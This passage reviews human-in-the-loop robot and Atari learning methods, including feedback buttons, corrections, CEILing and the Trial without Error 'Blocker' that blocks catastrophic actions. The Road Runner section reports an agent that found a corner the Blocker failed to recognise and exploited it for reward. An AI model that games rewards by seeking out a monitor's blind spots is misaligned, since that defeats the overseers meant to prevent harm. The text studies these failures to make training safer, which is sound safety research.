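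COACH learned all five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simple ones but failed at the two that the trainer built up from parts, such as going back and forth between a ball and a cylinder. It tended to forget earlier lessons. In one demonstration, the trainer used many rapid rewards to teach the robot to stay still near the ball, and then to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once, it drove forward. TAMER had interpreted the single reward as weaker approval of staying still, and so lowered its estimate of that approval below its estimate for driving forward. In COACH, any positive button press strengthens the action.

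This exposes a weakness in TAMER, but the only trainer had helped design COACH and used the teaching strategies it supports. An ordinary user might have had a different experience. MacGlashan and colleagues also argued that COACH reaches a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, if the feedback equals the advantage. But Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can behave sub-optimally under three kinds of feedback, including advantage feedback. They proposed a variant, E-COACH, and proved that it converges for all three.

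### Celemin's COACH: more or less of an action

Celemin's COACH stands for Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans. Celemin, Maeda and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement learning of motor skills using Policy Search and human corrective advice*, describe how it works. The person watches the learner and presses "more" or "less" just after an action that needs changing. Each control, such as steering or speed, can have its own pair of keys. The press gives a direction but no amount, so the method assumes an error of

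h × e × (|H(s)| + 0.05)

and moves the policy to reduce it. Here h is +1 or −1, e is a constant that the designer chooses, and H(s) is a learned prediction of the person's advice in state s.

The prediction sets the size of the step. If the person keeps pressing "more left" in similar states, H approaches 1 and the steps grow. If they alternate between "more" and "less", they are probably making fine adjustments, so H approaches 0 and the steps shrink. With e set to 2 degrees, the assumed error ranges from 0.1 to 2.1 degrees. To account for reaction time, Celemin's COACH uses TAMER's method of spreading each press over recent actions.

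Each key press moves the policy from where it is at that moment, so old corrections don't pull it back later the way the stored targets did in *From Action Labels to Sets*. *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (2019) notes that the method also needs no value function, because it uses no reward.

| | TAMER | MacGlashan's COACH | Celemin's COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons | good, bad | good, bad | more, less |
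| Meaning of a press | how good the action is | how the action compares with current behaviour | which way to change the action |
| What the system learns | a model of approval | a policy | a policy and a model of the advice |
| Actions a press applies to | a window of recent ones | one at a fixed delay, and earlier ones with fading weight | a window of recent ones |

Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar tested their COACH on standard control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, against ordinary reinforcement learning, learners trained on human rewards and punishments, and people operating the machines themselves. COACH learned faster and performed better in every experiment they reported. The problems had continuous actions, which suit corrections such as "more" and "less". TAMER has to find the action with the highest predicted approval, which is easy with five actions and harder with a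 continuous range of steering angles. The people in these experiments could also teach a good policy without being able to operate the machine well, so directional advice has some of the convenience of approval scores.

### Adding advice to policy search

The 2019 study first compared directional advice with demonstrations. Five people taught a simulated arm to write six letters, and another experiment repeated this on a real arm. The teachers began each letter with five demonstrations, then either gave five more or pressed direction keys while the arm wrote the letter five times.

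On the real arm, the direction keys reduced the error by about 84 per cent and the extra demonstrations by about 31 per cent. A single round of advice reduced it by 54 per cent, more than all five extra demonstrations. The simulated results were similar, and for the letter "p" the extra demonstrations slightly increased the error. A demonstration specifies every point of the letter, so in principle it contains far more information than a few key presses. But it also includes the wobble of the person's hand, whereas people pressed the keys where the arm was visibly wrong.

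The researchers then added this advice to policy search, a kind of reinforcement learning that tries random variations of a movement, scores each with a designed cost function, and shifts towards the better ones. The teacher could replace the random variation in a trial with advice, but the cost function still scored that trial, which limited the damage from bad advice.

The first task was to move a simulated arm through a given point at a given moment. Five people took part, and the researchers ran each method 20 times for 500 trials.

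| Joints in the arm | Trials to cut the cost by 95%, with advice | Trials without advice | Result after 500 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | under 50 | about 210 | better without advice (99.2% against 97.9%) |
| 10 | 30 | about 11 times as many | about equal |
| 50 | about 25 | more than 500 | better with advice (only 86.9% without) |

Advice helped most with the largest number of joints, which fits the precision argument. The teachers only had to indicate which way the tip of the arm should move, and a geometric model worked out the angles of all 50 joints. An arm with only two joints can reach a given position in few ways, so the model sometimes found no solution or a very different pose, and the advice then did harm. With two joints, plain policy search overtook the combined method after about 280 trials.

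The second task was ball-in-a-cup, in which a real arm with seven joints had to swing a ball on a string and catch it in a cup. Two teachers took part, one of them an author of the paper. Starting from a demonstration, plain policy search began to catch the ball at around the 60th trial. The combined method needed about 15 trials, and advice alone about 10. But with advice alone the improvement soon stopped, because the teachers couldn't see what to correct once the ball was landing in the cup. Plain search overtook advice alone after 75 to 80 trials, while the combined method kept improving and finished best.

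Advice worked better with a smaller cup, because the ball hit the rim when it was slightly off centre and the teachers could see the error and which way to correct it. How well the teachers could see errors therefore limited the learner as much as the choice of buttons did.

Celemin and colleagues put the overall speed-up from advice at 4 to 40 times, compared with random variation scored by a cost function. They didn't test a person with an approval button, so the figure doesn't measure how much better "more" or "less" is than "good" or "bad".

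### How people use the buttons

In a pilot study, Knox and colleagues asked 16 undergraduates to teach two simulated tasks, both with TAMER's buttons and by demonstration. Cart Pole involves balancing a pole on a moving cart. In Mountain Car, a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb out of a valley. Demonstration led to better policies in both tasks.

Demonstration's advantage was fragile, though. A coin toss decided which method each student used first, and 14 of the 16 started Cart Pole with feedback. When Knox and colleagues compared only the results from each student's second method, the difference almost disappeared. Feedback had also come much closer to demonstration in an earlier study whose teachers were better prepared. The researchers think that people need practice with approval buttons, whereas demonstrating is like playing a video game.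 They ran no significance tests because the sample was small, and they call it naive to declare either method superior.

One advantage of approval buttons was that policies learned from feedback performed at least as well after teaching as during it, while those learned from demonstration did no better than the demonstrations and often did worse. A teacher giving feedback watches the learner act on its own policy and can see its weaknesses, whereas a teacher who is demonstrating sees only their own driving and finds out about the learner's mistakes afterwards.

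In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020) studied the accuracy of human feedback. They explained the best strategy for Mountain Car to 20 people with no background in machine learning. Ten of them judged the car's last action as right or wrong, and the other ten told it to go left or right next. Participants had half a second per step and could stop whenever they liked.

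The people who named actions gave advice in more than twice as many steps as those who judged them, and their advice was nearly twice as accurate. With only two actions to recommend, each instruction carried at most one bit, the same as a verdict, so the bit counts in the steering example don't explain the difference in accuracy. Bignold and colleagues suggest delay is the cause. In Mountain Car the best action usually stays the same for many steps, so an instruction to go left is probably still right if it arrives one step late. But a late "wrong" is applied to whatever the learner did next, and an untrained learner may have switched to the right action by then. Their system applied each press to the current step, without TAMER's allowance for reaction time, so delay was especially damaging to the accuracy of verdicts.

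The study may also have put verdicts at a disadvantage by counting a press as accurate only if it matched the best possible action. If MacGlashan and colleagues are right that people also approve of actions that are merely better than the learner's usual behavior, the study would have counted such approval as a mistake. About two-thirds of the verdicts were positive.

The study is also small in other ways, since each person taught for one episode and gave advice in only about nine steps on average. The researchers set their threshold for statistical significance at p = 0.1146, which is the p-value of one of the differences they counted as significant. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the differences in accuracy and in the number of advised steps are still significant, but the difference in the share of steps with advice isn't. The researchers didn't measure which group's learner did better,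 and instead cite an earlier comparison by Griffith and colleagues. In that comparison, recommended actions usually helped more than TAMER-style verdicts, but the teacher was simulated.

A finer scale is another way to get more information from a score. In *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) recruited 90 online workers to judge short clips of a robot arm reaching for a button. Half rated each clip as good or bad, and the other half scored it from 0 to 10. The researchers showed every clip twice without telling the workers.

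People gave the same good-or-bad verdict both times for 76 per cent of clips, but the same score for only 25 per cent. If scores within two points of each other count as agreeing, the figure for scores rises to 78 per cent. Even with this allowance, scores are less likely than verdicts to agree by chance. Scores picked evenly at random would agree only about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random verdicts. Scoring also took almost no extra time.

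Yu and colleagues then built a filter called STEADY, which interprets each score relative to the same person's other scores. It splits that person's scores into a favourable and an unfavourable group that are as far apart as possible, then gives each score a weight based on its position relative to both groups, so a 6 can count as praise from a harsh judge but as criticism from a generous one. Yu's team trained a separate TAMER learner on each person's feedback and tested the results on the real robot, where the total reward could range from −50 to 14.

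Learners trained on the rescaled scores earned 4.2 points more on average than those trained on good-or-bad verdicts. Without STEADY, learners trained on the 0-to-10 scores earned about 0.9 points less than those trained on verdicts. So the extra detail helped only after the system adjusted for how each person used the scale. The workers also rated recordings at their own pace, which removed the problem of delay, and the robot wasn't learning while they watched.

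Yu and colleagues didn't test corrective actions. Metz and colleagues compared ratings with corrections in 2025, but they used only simulated teachers, which don't give feedback late or judge a poorly performing learner more leniently, as human teachers can.

### Mistakes during teaching

In TAMER and both versions of COACH, the learner acts first and the teacher gives feedback afterwards. This does no harm in Mountain Car, where the worst outcome is a slow run. But a real car at 50 kilometres an hour travels between 3 and 11 metres in the 0.2 to 0.8 seconds it takes someone to press a button. Because the feedback comes too late, "more left" is no better than "bad" at preventing a first collision, although it may help prevent a second.

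None of these studies counted accidents. Knox and colleagues came closest by measuring task performance during teaching. Demonstration did better on this measure too, as expected, since a student was in control from the start instead of an untrained learner. Directional advice can reduce the number of bad attempts, as it did in ball-in-a-cup, but the robot still has to make some. Celemin and colleagues warn that people may be unable to give useful advice when a machine moves quickly and in complicated ways, as a drone does. In such cases, they expect their method to learn not much faster than ordinary reinforcement learning.

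## A robot arm taught with both signals: CEILing

In *Correct Me if I am Wrong*, Eugenio Chisari and colleagues describe CEILing (Corrective and Evaluative Interactive Learning), a method in which a human teacher can label a robot arm's behaviour as good or bad and can also correct the arm by overriding it. The same people also taught the same tasks with only one of the two signals, so the study shows how much each contributes.

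### The training loop

Twenty times a second, the learner receives an image from a camera on the arm's wrist, along with the positions of the joints and gripper. It outputs seven numbers: six move and rotate the gripper, and one opens or closes it. *Correct Me if I am Wrong* sets out the training as follows:

1. The teacher demonstrates the task ten times, and the network trains on these demonstrations for two minutes. Without them, the teacher would have to override almost every step of the first attempts.
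2. The learner attempts the task while the teacher watches. Every step counts as good unless the teacher does something.
3. If the arm goes wrong in a way that is easy to fix, the teacher steers it with a gamepad. The system adds the teacher's input to the learner's own action, so the teacher can adjust one or two controls and leave the rest alone.
4. If the problem is hard to fix, the teacher presses a button, and every step from then on counts as bad until they press it again.
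5. The system stores each state with the action that the arm carried out and a weight q. The network trains on this data continuously, including while the arm is moving.

The weight is 1 for an approved action, 0 for a bad one and α for a corrected one, where α is the number of uncorrected steps divided by the number of corrected steps. If the teacher corrects 15 steps in every 100, α is 85/15, or about 5.7, so the 15 corrected steps together count as much as the other 85. The loss for each step is

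−q log π(a | s).

The policy is a bell curve of fixed width centred on the network's output, so minimising this loss means minimising q times the squared distance between that output and the stored action.

A weight of zero removes a bad action from training but doesn't push the learner away from it, whereas in TAMER a "bad" press lowers the action's predicted approval. An approved action also has very little effect at first, because the learner is copying its own output and the distance between its action and the target is zero. It only has an effect later, when it helps keep training on other steps from changing that behaviour. After the ten demonstrations, only corrections supply actions that the learner wouldn't have chosen itself.

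### Twelve teachers in simulation

Twelve people aged 24 to 32 practised with the controls for five minutes and then taught a simulated arm. Five people taught each of the four tasks, and every teacher used all the methods. After 100 training attempts, the learner made 100 attempts without help.

Besides CEILing, the teachers used three interactive methods. The first used only good-or-bad labels and discarded the steps labeled bad. HG-DAgger trained only on corrected steps. Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR) trained on both corrected and uncorrected steps, so an uncorrected step counted as approved. All of them started from ten demonstrations. The table also includes plain copying of 10 or 100 demonstrations.

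| Success rate (%) | Close microwave | Push button | Lift saucepan lid | Unplug charger | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 demonstrations | 78 | 25 | 28 | 20 | 38 |
| Labels only | 81 | 41 | 42 | 32 | 49 |
| HG-DAgger | 74 | 80 | 71 | 66 | 73 |
| IWR | 88 | 92 | 80 | 81 | 85 |
| CEILing | 92 | 94 | 91 | 90 | 92 |
| 100 demonstrations | 88 | 80 | 56 | 74 | 75 |

Most of the gain came from corrections. Compared with training on the ten demonstrations alone, adding only labels raised the average by 11 points, and adding only corrections raised it by 35. Keeping the uncorrected steps added about 12 more, and letting the teacher discard bad ones added another 6 or 7. Teaching with labels alone also took longer, at 22 to 29 minutes per task compared with 16 to 21 for CEILing. CEILing's teachers corrected 14 to 21 per cent of steps and labelled only 1 to 7 per cent as bad.

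The advantage of CEILing over IWR is the least certain of these differences. It ranges from 2 to 11 points, and the standard deviation between teachers is 5 to 12 points. But most teachers did better with CEILing than with IWR, which is stronger evidence than the averages.

Chisari and colleagues also tried two standard reinforcement learning algorithms with a success label as the only reward. Neither solved the tasks, but both started without demonstrations, so this doesn't show what success labels could add to a partly trained learner. HIL-SERL, a later method, combines success labels with human takeovers on real robots.

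### What the "bad" label added

IWR assumes that the teacher can correct every mistake. In practice, the arm sometimes knocked an object off the table, after which no correction could help. Sometimes the gripper twisted as it pressed against a lid, or the position of the joints prevented the arm from carrying out the teacher's command. Teachers also got tired or distracted. Under IWR, the learner then copies the failed behaviour as if the teacher had approved it, whereas CEILing gives the teacher a button to keep those steps out of the training data.

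All participants said this option helped. The less skilled ones used it more and benefited more, probably because they could often see that the arm was failing without knowing how to correct it. The success rate depended on the quality of a person's feedback rather than the number of corrections.

The button affects only the steps after the teacher presses it, so bad steps taken while the teacher was still reacting stay labeled as good. Chisari and colleagues think these timing errors partly explain why labels alone gave poor results. The same errors occur in CEILing, but the corrections that follow them carry more weight.

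### The physical arm

The researchers then taught a real arm four other tasks, again with 100 training attempts per method, and tested each policy 50 times.

| Success rate (%) | Reach | Push box | Pick up cube | Pull plug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 demonstrations | 96 | 60 | 28 | 58 |
| HG-DAgger | 72 | 72 | 90 | 74 |
| IWR | 90 | 78 | 86 | 78 |
| CEILing | 98 | 78 | 98 | 80 |

No session lasted longer than 41 minutes, including the time to reset the objects. CEILing's teachers corrected 3 to 16 per cent of steps and labelled 1 or 2 per cent as bad. CEILing's advantage over IWR again varied by task, with six more successes out of 50 for the cube, one more for the plug and none for the box.

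Chisari and colleagues left the policies trained on labels alone or on ten demonstrations out of the real-arm tests because those policies performed too poorly and were unsafe to run. This supports the view that corrections produce safer finished policies, although it rests on the researchers' judgement rather than a count of accidents. It is weaker evidence about safety during training, because CEILing also starts from a policy trained on only ten demonstrations, and the person holding the gamepad made its early attempts acceptable.

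### A language model as the teacher

*LLM-based Interactive Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Werner, Chu and colleagues, 2025) replaces CEILing's human teacher with a large language model. In its method, LLM-iTeach, the model (Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters) writes a Python program before training starts, because consulting the model while the arm moves would be too slow. The model first breaks the task into steps, then writes code that calculates an action for each step and checks when to go on to the next. The program receives the exact positions of the objects from the simulator.

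During training, the program calculates its own action 20 times a second and compares it with the learner's. If the angle between the two is less than 20 degrees, the learner's action counts as approved and the arm carries it out. Otherwise, the program's action replaces it. Each approved step has a weight of 1, and each corrected step has a weight equal to the total number of steps in the attempt divided by the number of corrected steps. There is no "bad" label because the program always has an alternative action, but the system discards attempts that take too long.

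On CEILing's four simulated tasks, Werner and colleagues' learner averaged 85 per cent after 100 attempts and 93 per cent after 400. They conclude that language models can teach as effectively as people, but their learner needed four times as many attempts to match CEILing's result. After 100 attempts it was no better than a learner that had only copied 100 demonstrations by the program. The comparison with human teachers is also inexact, because only CEILing's learner had to control the gripper's rotation.

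They also tested each kind of feedback separately:

- With approvals alone, a learner without starting demonstrations never completed a task. A learner with ten demonstrations stayed at about the level those had given it, however long it trained.
- With corrections alone, the learner reached about the same level as the program, which succeeded 89 per cent of the time when it controlled the arm directly.
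- With both, the learner slightly outperformed the program.

The first result is expected from the loss function, since approved actions are the learner's own. Werner and colleagues attribute the extra gain from using both signals to exploration, because approval lets the learner try actions that differ slightly from the program's. But their test changes two things at once. In the corrections-only version, the program overrides every action, so the method becomes behavioural cloning. Adding approvals also lets the learner control the arm and reach states through its own mistakes, and this alone could explain the gain.

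The learner didn't outperform its teacher on harder tasks. When stacking two blocks, the teaching program succeeded 62 per cent of the time and the learner 25 per cent. The program also left out some facts about the physical world. It tried to close the microwave by its handle, although pushing any part of the door would have worked. Because the program needs exact object positions, it can't yet teach a robot in an ordinary room.

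### Imperfect corrections and an imperfect reward

In CEILing, the teacher provides the scalar feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) instead combined corrections with a proxy reward, a designed reward that only roughly describes the task. They assumed that both the corrections and the proxy reward could be wrong. Their algorithm, ICoPro, repeats three phases.

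In the first, the learner acts on its own, and the teacher then reviews short recordings of 10 to 25 steps. In each recording, the teacher may name a better action for one state. The teacher corrects at most 1 per cent of all steps.

In the second phase, the learner adjusts its value function Q to agree with the corrections. For a corrected action a* in state s, the loss is

max over a of [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a*),

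where m(a) is 0 for the corrected action and 0.05 for any other. Suppose the teacher recommends braking, which the learner values at 0.50, while it values accelerating at 0.60. The loss is 0.60 + 0.05 − 0.50 = 0.15, and it reaches zero once braking is worth at least 0.05 more than every alternative. This phase ends when the learner's preferred action matches the teacher's in 98 per cent of the corrected states.

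The third phase adds the proxy reward. The learner moves the value of each action towards the reward it received plus 0.99 times the value of the best action in the next state. Values therefore spread to earlier states, so a correction can also change the learner's choices in the steps before it. The learner still minimizes the loss from the second phase so that it doesn't forget the corrections. For states without a correction, it uses the preferred action of a slightly older copy of itself as the label. This keeps the policy from changing too abruptly and reduces the number of human labels needed.

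The tests used ten Atari games and a motorway driving simulator with five actions. In most tests, the teacher was another trained network. The table gives scores for four games with the larger number of corrections, which was between 2,000 and 16,000. "Corrections only" is the better of two methods, one that learned during training and one that copied all the corrections at the end.

| Game | Proxy reward only | Corrections only | Both | Simulated teacher |
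|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 2 | 25 | 62 | 66 |
| Seaquest | 707 | 790 | 1,275 | 1,072 |
| Alien | 1,320 | 2,360 | 2,360 | 2,909 |
| Hero | 19,414 | 14,289 | 23,344 | 26,866 |

Using both signals usually worked best, but in Alien, adding the reward to the corrections did not improve results. In Hero, the reward alone worked better than corrections alone. When Jiang and colleagues halved the number of corrections in that game, the combination scored 17,863, less than the reward alone.

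The results from these games are weak evidence that corrections repair a faulty reward, because the simulated teachers had trained on the same proxy reward as the learners, but for longer. In Seaquest, the teacher had trained for 4.6 million steps and the learner for 2 million. The corrections may mainly have substituted for the extra training.

Another test comes close to comparing "bad" labels with corrective actions. The researchers kept the same schedule of corrections but replaced each corrective action with a reward of −1 for the action the teacher had rejected. All other actions received 0. The learner learned nothing in the driving simulator, Boxing or Seaquest. With so few labels, most bad actions received no penalty, and a penalty didn't identify a better action. In Boxing, corrective actions alone were enough for a score of 25.

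### When each signal repairs the other

The clearest evidence that corrections can compensate for a flawed reward comes from human teachers, who gave fewer than 500 corrections per task. In Seaquest, the proxy reward gives points for shooting fish but not for rescuing divers. A learner with human corrections rescued 3.2 divers per game on average, compared with 1.9 for the simulated teacher. The proxy reward also helped, because copying the human corrections without it led to only 2.1 rescues.

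The reward also compensated for random mistakes in the teacher's corrections. ICoPro still performed well when up to a quarter of the simulated teacher's corrections were random, and it clearly outperformed the teacher when half of them were. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, a learner scored above 10 with a teacher that scored about −15. But with a bad enough teacher, more corrections could make the learner worse.

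Jiang and colleagues suggest that these results occur because the two signals tend to be wrong in different situations. They leave the theoretical question of when this holds to future work. If a reward ignores tailgating and the teacher habitually tailgates, neither signal can correct the other.

In the driving experiment with human teachers, the proxy reward penalised only crashes, and the instructions were to drive as fast as possible without crashing and to overtake where possible. The car trained with this reward averaged 29 on a speed range of 19 to 30 and crashed in 22 per cent of test episodes. A car trained to copy the corrections without the reward was slightly slower and crashed in 41 per cent. The reward therefore made the policy safer, though still far from safe. Neither the reward nor the corrections prevented crashes during training, because the teachers only saw the recordings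 afterwards.

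## Blocking dangerous actions in Atari games: Trial without Error

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) made it a person's main job to prevent every accident, unlike in the experiments described so far, and counted the accidents that still happened during training. They used Atari games, where accidents do no real harm, so they could also train learners without this protection for comparison.

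### Why a penalty comes too late

A learner that starts with no knowledge can only find out that an action is bad by taking it, or a similar one, and receiving a low reward. A larger penalty doesn't prevent the first accident. If a self-driving car loses a million points for hitting a pedestrian, it still has to hit one before the penalty affects its behavior.

Saunders and colleagues call an action catastrophic if the person overseeing the learner considers it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For example, a car may drive too slowly while it learns but may not hit anyone. Penalties alone can't make training safe by this standard.

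A person who blocks a dangerous action prevents the accident and can still penalise the attempt, so the learner gets the same low score as it would for a real accident. A block with a penalty gives the learner little more information than a "bad" button does, but it is safer because the person decides what the machine does next.

The learner never sees what a blocked action would have led to, so it can't discover when the overseer was wrong to block it. In Space Invaders, for example, a player can shoot a slit through their own barriers and fire from behind it, but the overseers blocked all shots at the barriers. Their learner didn't seem to need this strategy, but in another task a block could rule out the best policy.

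Saunders and colleagues also considered two alternatives. Training in simulation would require accurate simulations of people, which they think are infeasible for many tasks. Copying demonstrations makes the start of training safer, but later reinforcement learning can introduce new dangerous behaviour.

### From a human overseer to a learned blocker

Their scheme has six steps:

1. The learner proposes an action. The game runs slowly enough for the person to judge it before the game carries it out.
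2. If the action is catastrophic, the person blocks it and sends a safe action to the game instead.
3. The learner receives a penalty in place of the reward that the safe action earned.
4. The system records each state and proposed action, and whether the person blocked it.
5. After about four and a half hours, the researchers pause the game and train a classifier, the Blocker, to predict the person's decisions.
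6. The Blocker replaces the person, and the game runs at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours. The Blocker stays in place permanently.

The Blocker gives each proposed action a number between 0 and 1 and blocks it if the number is above a threshold. If the threshold is too high, catastrophic actions get through, and if it is too low, the Blocker stops so many harmless actions that the learner can't play. Saunders and colleagues suggest starting low and raising the threshold until the learner can learn the game.

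### Catastrophes in three games

The researchers chose catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment, so the two of them who served as overseers needed no skill at the games. The table compares learners with no oversight, learners that received only penalties, and learners under the full scheme. Saunders and colleagues' charts show the totals for the first two only roughly, so for those the table gives the top of each chart's scale.

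| Game | Catastrophe | Safe substitute | No oversight | Penalty only | Blocking and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | move up | up to 800,000 | up to 80 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | player shoots their own barriers | same action without firing | up to 1,000,000 | up to 180,000 | 0 |
| Road Runner | player loses a life on Level 1 | learner must choose again | up to 60,000 | up to 14,000 | reduced, not zero |

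In Road Runner, the scheme reduced deaths from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000, which is still about 100 deaths in a million frames. Blocking didn't appear to slow learning in any of the games. The protected learners seemed to improve faster than the penalty-only ones and earned more reward.

The penalty-only learners also began with a person blocking every catastrophe, but after that they could carry out any action. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the total reward they could earn in an episode, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. The comparison is weaker in Space Invaders because the learning algorithm reduced every reward to +1 or −1, so the penalty couldn't outweigh the other rewards in the game.

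### Why penalty-only learners kept having accidents

In Pong, the penalty-only learner soon avoided most catastrophes but never stopped causing some. To find out why, Saunders and colleagues took a learner that had mastered the game with blocking and measured how often it still attempted a catastrophe. They varied whether it was still learning and whether it sampled actions from its policy or always took the most probable one.

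| Attempted catastrophes per episode | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

The learner's repeated attempts at catastrophic actions seem to come mainly from catastrophic forgetting, where a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on newer data. Random choice of actions is a less likely main cause, because always taking the most probable action increased the number of attempts while the learner was still learning. Switching off learning reduced attempts under both rules for choosing actions. Once the learner avoids the bottom of the screen, its recent experience contains almost no penalties. Updates that improve its play elsewhere can then also change what it does near the bottom, until it tries the forbidden move again and relearns to avoid it. Even after the learner had mastered Pong,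 the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

A Blocker stops lapses that would otherwise cause accidents. In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) saw the same pattern in simulated control tasks, where an unprotected learner kept causing catastrophes even after its performance had levelled off. They reduced the problem by storing safe and unsafe experience separately.

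### How the Road Runner blocker failed

In Road Runner, the learner can earn more points by dying at the right moment on Level 1 and repeating part of the level than by struggling through Level 2. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual ways of doing this, but after 16 million frames the learner found that it could wait in the top right corner for the coyote to kill it. The Blocker didn't detect the danger, and the death rate rose almost to that of an unprotected learner.

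Saunders and colleagues think the corner looked too different from the images in the Blocker's training data. This is a case of distribution shift, and the reward makes it worse. As the learner explores, it finds the Blocker's mistakes by chance and becomes more likely to return to any that earn points. The penalty doesn't discourage this, because the system only penalises actions that the Blocker recognises as catastrophic.

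Some of the mistakes came from the human labels. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labelling errors in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker, which reduced deaths by a factor of 20. In Pong, where the Blocker only had to recognise a paddle near the bottom of the screen, it stopped every catastrophe, even for a learner that had been rewarded for causing them.

### How human hours grow with rarity

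A Blocker needs examples of catastrophic actions, and the person has to watch many safe actions while waiting for them. Saunders and colleagues estimate the person's time as

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time needed to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120. Multiplying these gives about 16,000 seconds, or a little over four hours.

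The learner attempted catastrophes often at first, which kept ρ low. After 200,000 frames it had learned to avoid them, and ρ rose to about 100,000. If the person had started with a learner that was already this careful, the same 120 examples would have taken

0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds,

or about 110 days of watching without a break. So a safer learner makes its Blocker more expensive to train. Starting with demonstrations, as CEILing does, would probably raise the cost in the same way.

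Places that are hard to reach create a similar problem. In Montezuma's Revenge, another Atari game, a learner might need 100 million frames to visit every room with a ledge it could fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimate that overseeing those frames would take at least a year. At the pace of their Pong overseers, it would take about two and a half years.

The researchers had the same problem in Space Invaders. After the overseer blocked shots at the left barrier, the learner stayed at the left edge of the screen and rarely went under the other two barriers. Collecting examples under those barriers would have taken an estimated 70 hours, so the researchers started some episodes in the middle or on the right. More generally, they suggest using learners that seek out catastrophes early, or calling the person only when the learner approaches danger or enters unfamiliar states. But the second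 approach needs an alarm that never misses a new danger, which is as hard to build as a perfect Blocker.

### Predicting what happens next

Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, tried to reduce the experience needed. Their system first learns a model that predicts the next state and reward. A planner generates random sequences of actions, uses the model to predict where each leads, and takes the first action of the best sequence. An ordinary learner then copies the planner's successful attempts and continues learning from there. A person blocks dangerous actions for up to the first 1,000 steps, after which a Blocker takes over.

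They tested this in two small grid worlds with four possible moves, one containing fire and the other surrounded by water.

| Catastrophes during training | Fire | Water |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 162 | 188 |
| Ordinary learner with Blocker | 54 | 157 |
| Planner first | 49 | 100 |
| Planner first, with Blocker | 7 | 22 |

The planner alone prevented more catastrophes than the Blocker alone, probably because the learner needed less trial and error. The planner also provided better training data for the Blocker. With 1,000 labelled steps from the planner, the Blocker caught every dangerous action in a separate test set from the water world, compared with 96 per cent when the data came from an ordinary learner. Yet the learner this Blocker protected still ended up in the water 22 times. A perfect test score doesn't guarantee safe training, because the learner may reach states that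 the test set didn't cover.

The grid worlds don't test whether the overseer can see danger coming early enough. Saunders and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing catastrophes that a player can prevent at the last moment. They point out that a player may lose a point in Pong because of a mistake made hundreds of frames earlier, when the overseer might see nothing to block.

Xu and colleagues tested this with a simulated puck that had to avoid an obstacle. In one version, the puck could stop within one step. In the other, it needed about 13 steps to stop from full speed, so a Blocker that judged only the next action would react too late. Their adaptation of the 2017 scheme worked in the first version but failed in the second. It also failed in tasks with a simulated arm and a four-legged walker.

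The researchers' own method uses a learned model to predict several steps ahead. If the Blocker detects a catastrophe anywhere in the prediction, a planner replaces the current action. This almost eliminated catastrophes in both puck tasks. Because the model predicted which earlier actions would lead to contact with the obstacle, people only had to label the contact itself as unsafe, which took three to five hours per task. However, the model has to predict far enough ahead, and the researchers set the number of steps by hand for each task.

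### Using the substitute action as a lesson

*Trial without Error* makes little use of the safe action to teach the learner. If the Pong learner proposes moving down and the Blocker substitutes "up", the learner receives a penalty for "down", but nothing trains it to copy "up". Road Runner has no fixed substitute, so the learner has to keep choosing until the Blocker accepts an action. As in the steering example, learning little from the safe action matters more when there are many actions to choose from.

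The penalty still helps the agent learn. When Xu and colleagues blocked dangerous actions without penalising them, the puck's policy never settled on the best solution. RLIF, a later method, uses the intervention itself as the negative reward.

*Trial without Error* could have trained the learner on the safe actions too. *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2020) describes a scheme in which a classifier detects unsafe states and hands control to a policy trained on human demonstrations. The learner then trains on that policy's actions along with its own.

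*Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to a real robot arm. Before each action, a learned model predicts whether a failure is likely in the next few steps. If so, a recovery policy trained on human demonstrations takes over, and its actions become part of the learner's training data. Over 50 training episodes in each of three tasks, failures that needed a person's help fell by an average of 73.1 per cent compared with the same learning method without protection. In simulation the reduction was 43.6 per cent.

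Preparing each real task took only 30 to 60 minutes of human control, partly because people deliberately steered the arm into failures instead of waiting for them. This produces examples of otherwise rare catastrophes, but it is only acceptable when the failures do little harm, so it could not be used to collect examples of a car hitting pedestrians. In one of the tasks, the researchers only assumed that the object was fragile.

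Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, automated more of the teacher's work. Their system learns when to leave control with the learner, when to steer the arm back to a demonstrated path, and when to use a program written for the task. Across five real tasks, people controlled 0.77 per cent of training steps, compared with 54.03 per cent under HIL-SERL, and average success was 89.67 per cent, compared with 83.67 per cent. The automatic helpers controlled more than half of the steps, and the learner also trained on their actions. A person still stood ready to override the robot, mostly early in training when it might enter an unsafe state. Lin and colleagues report no accident counts, so the lower human workload isn't evidence that training became safer.

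### Whether the blocker can ever be removed

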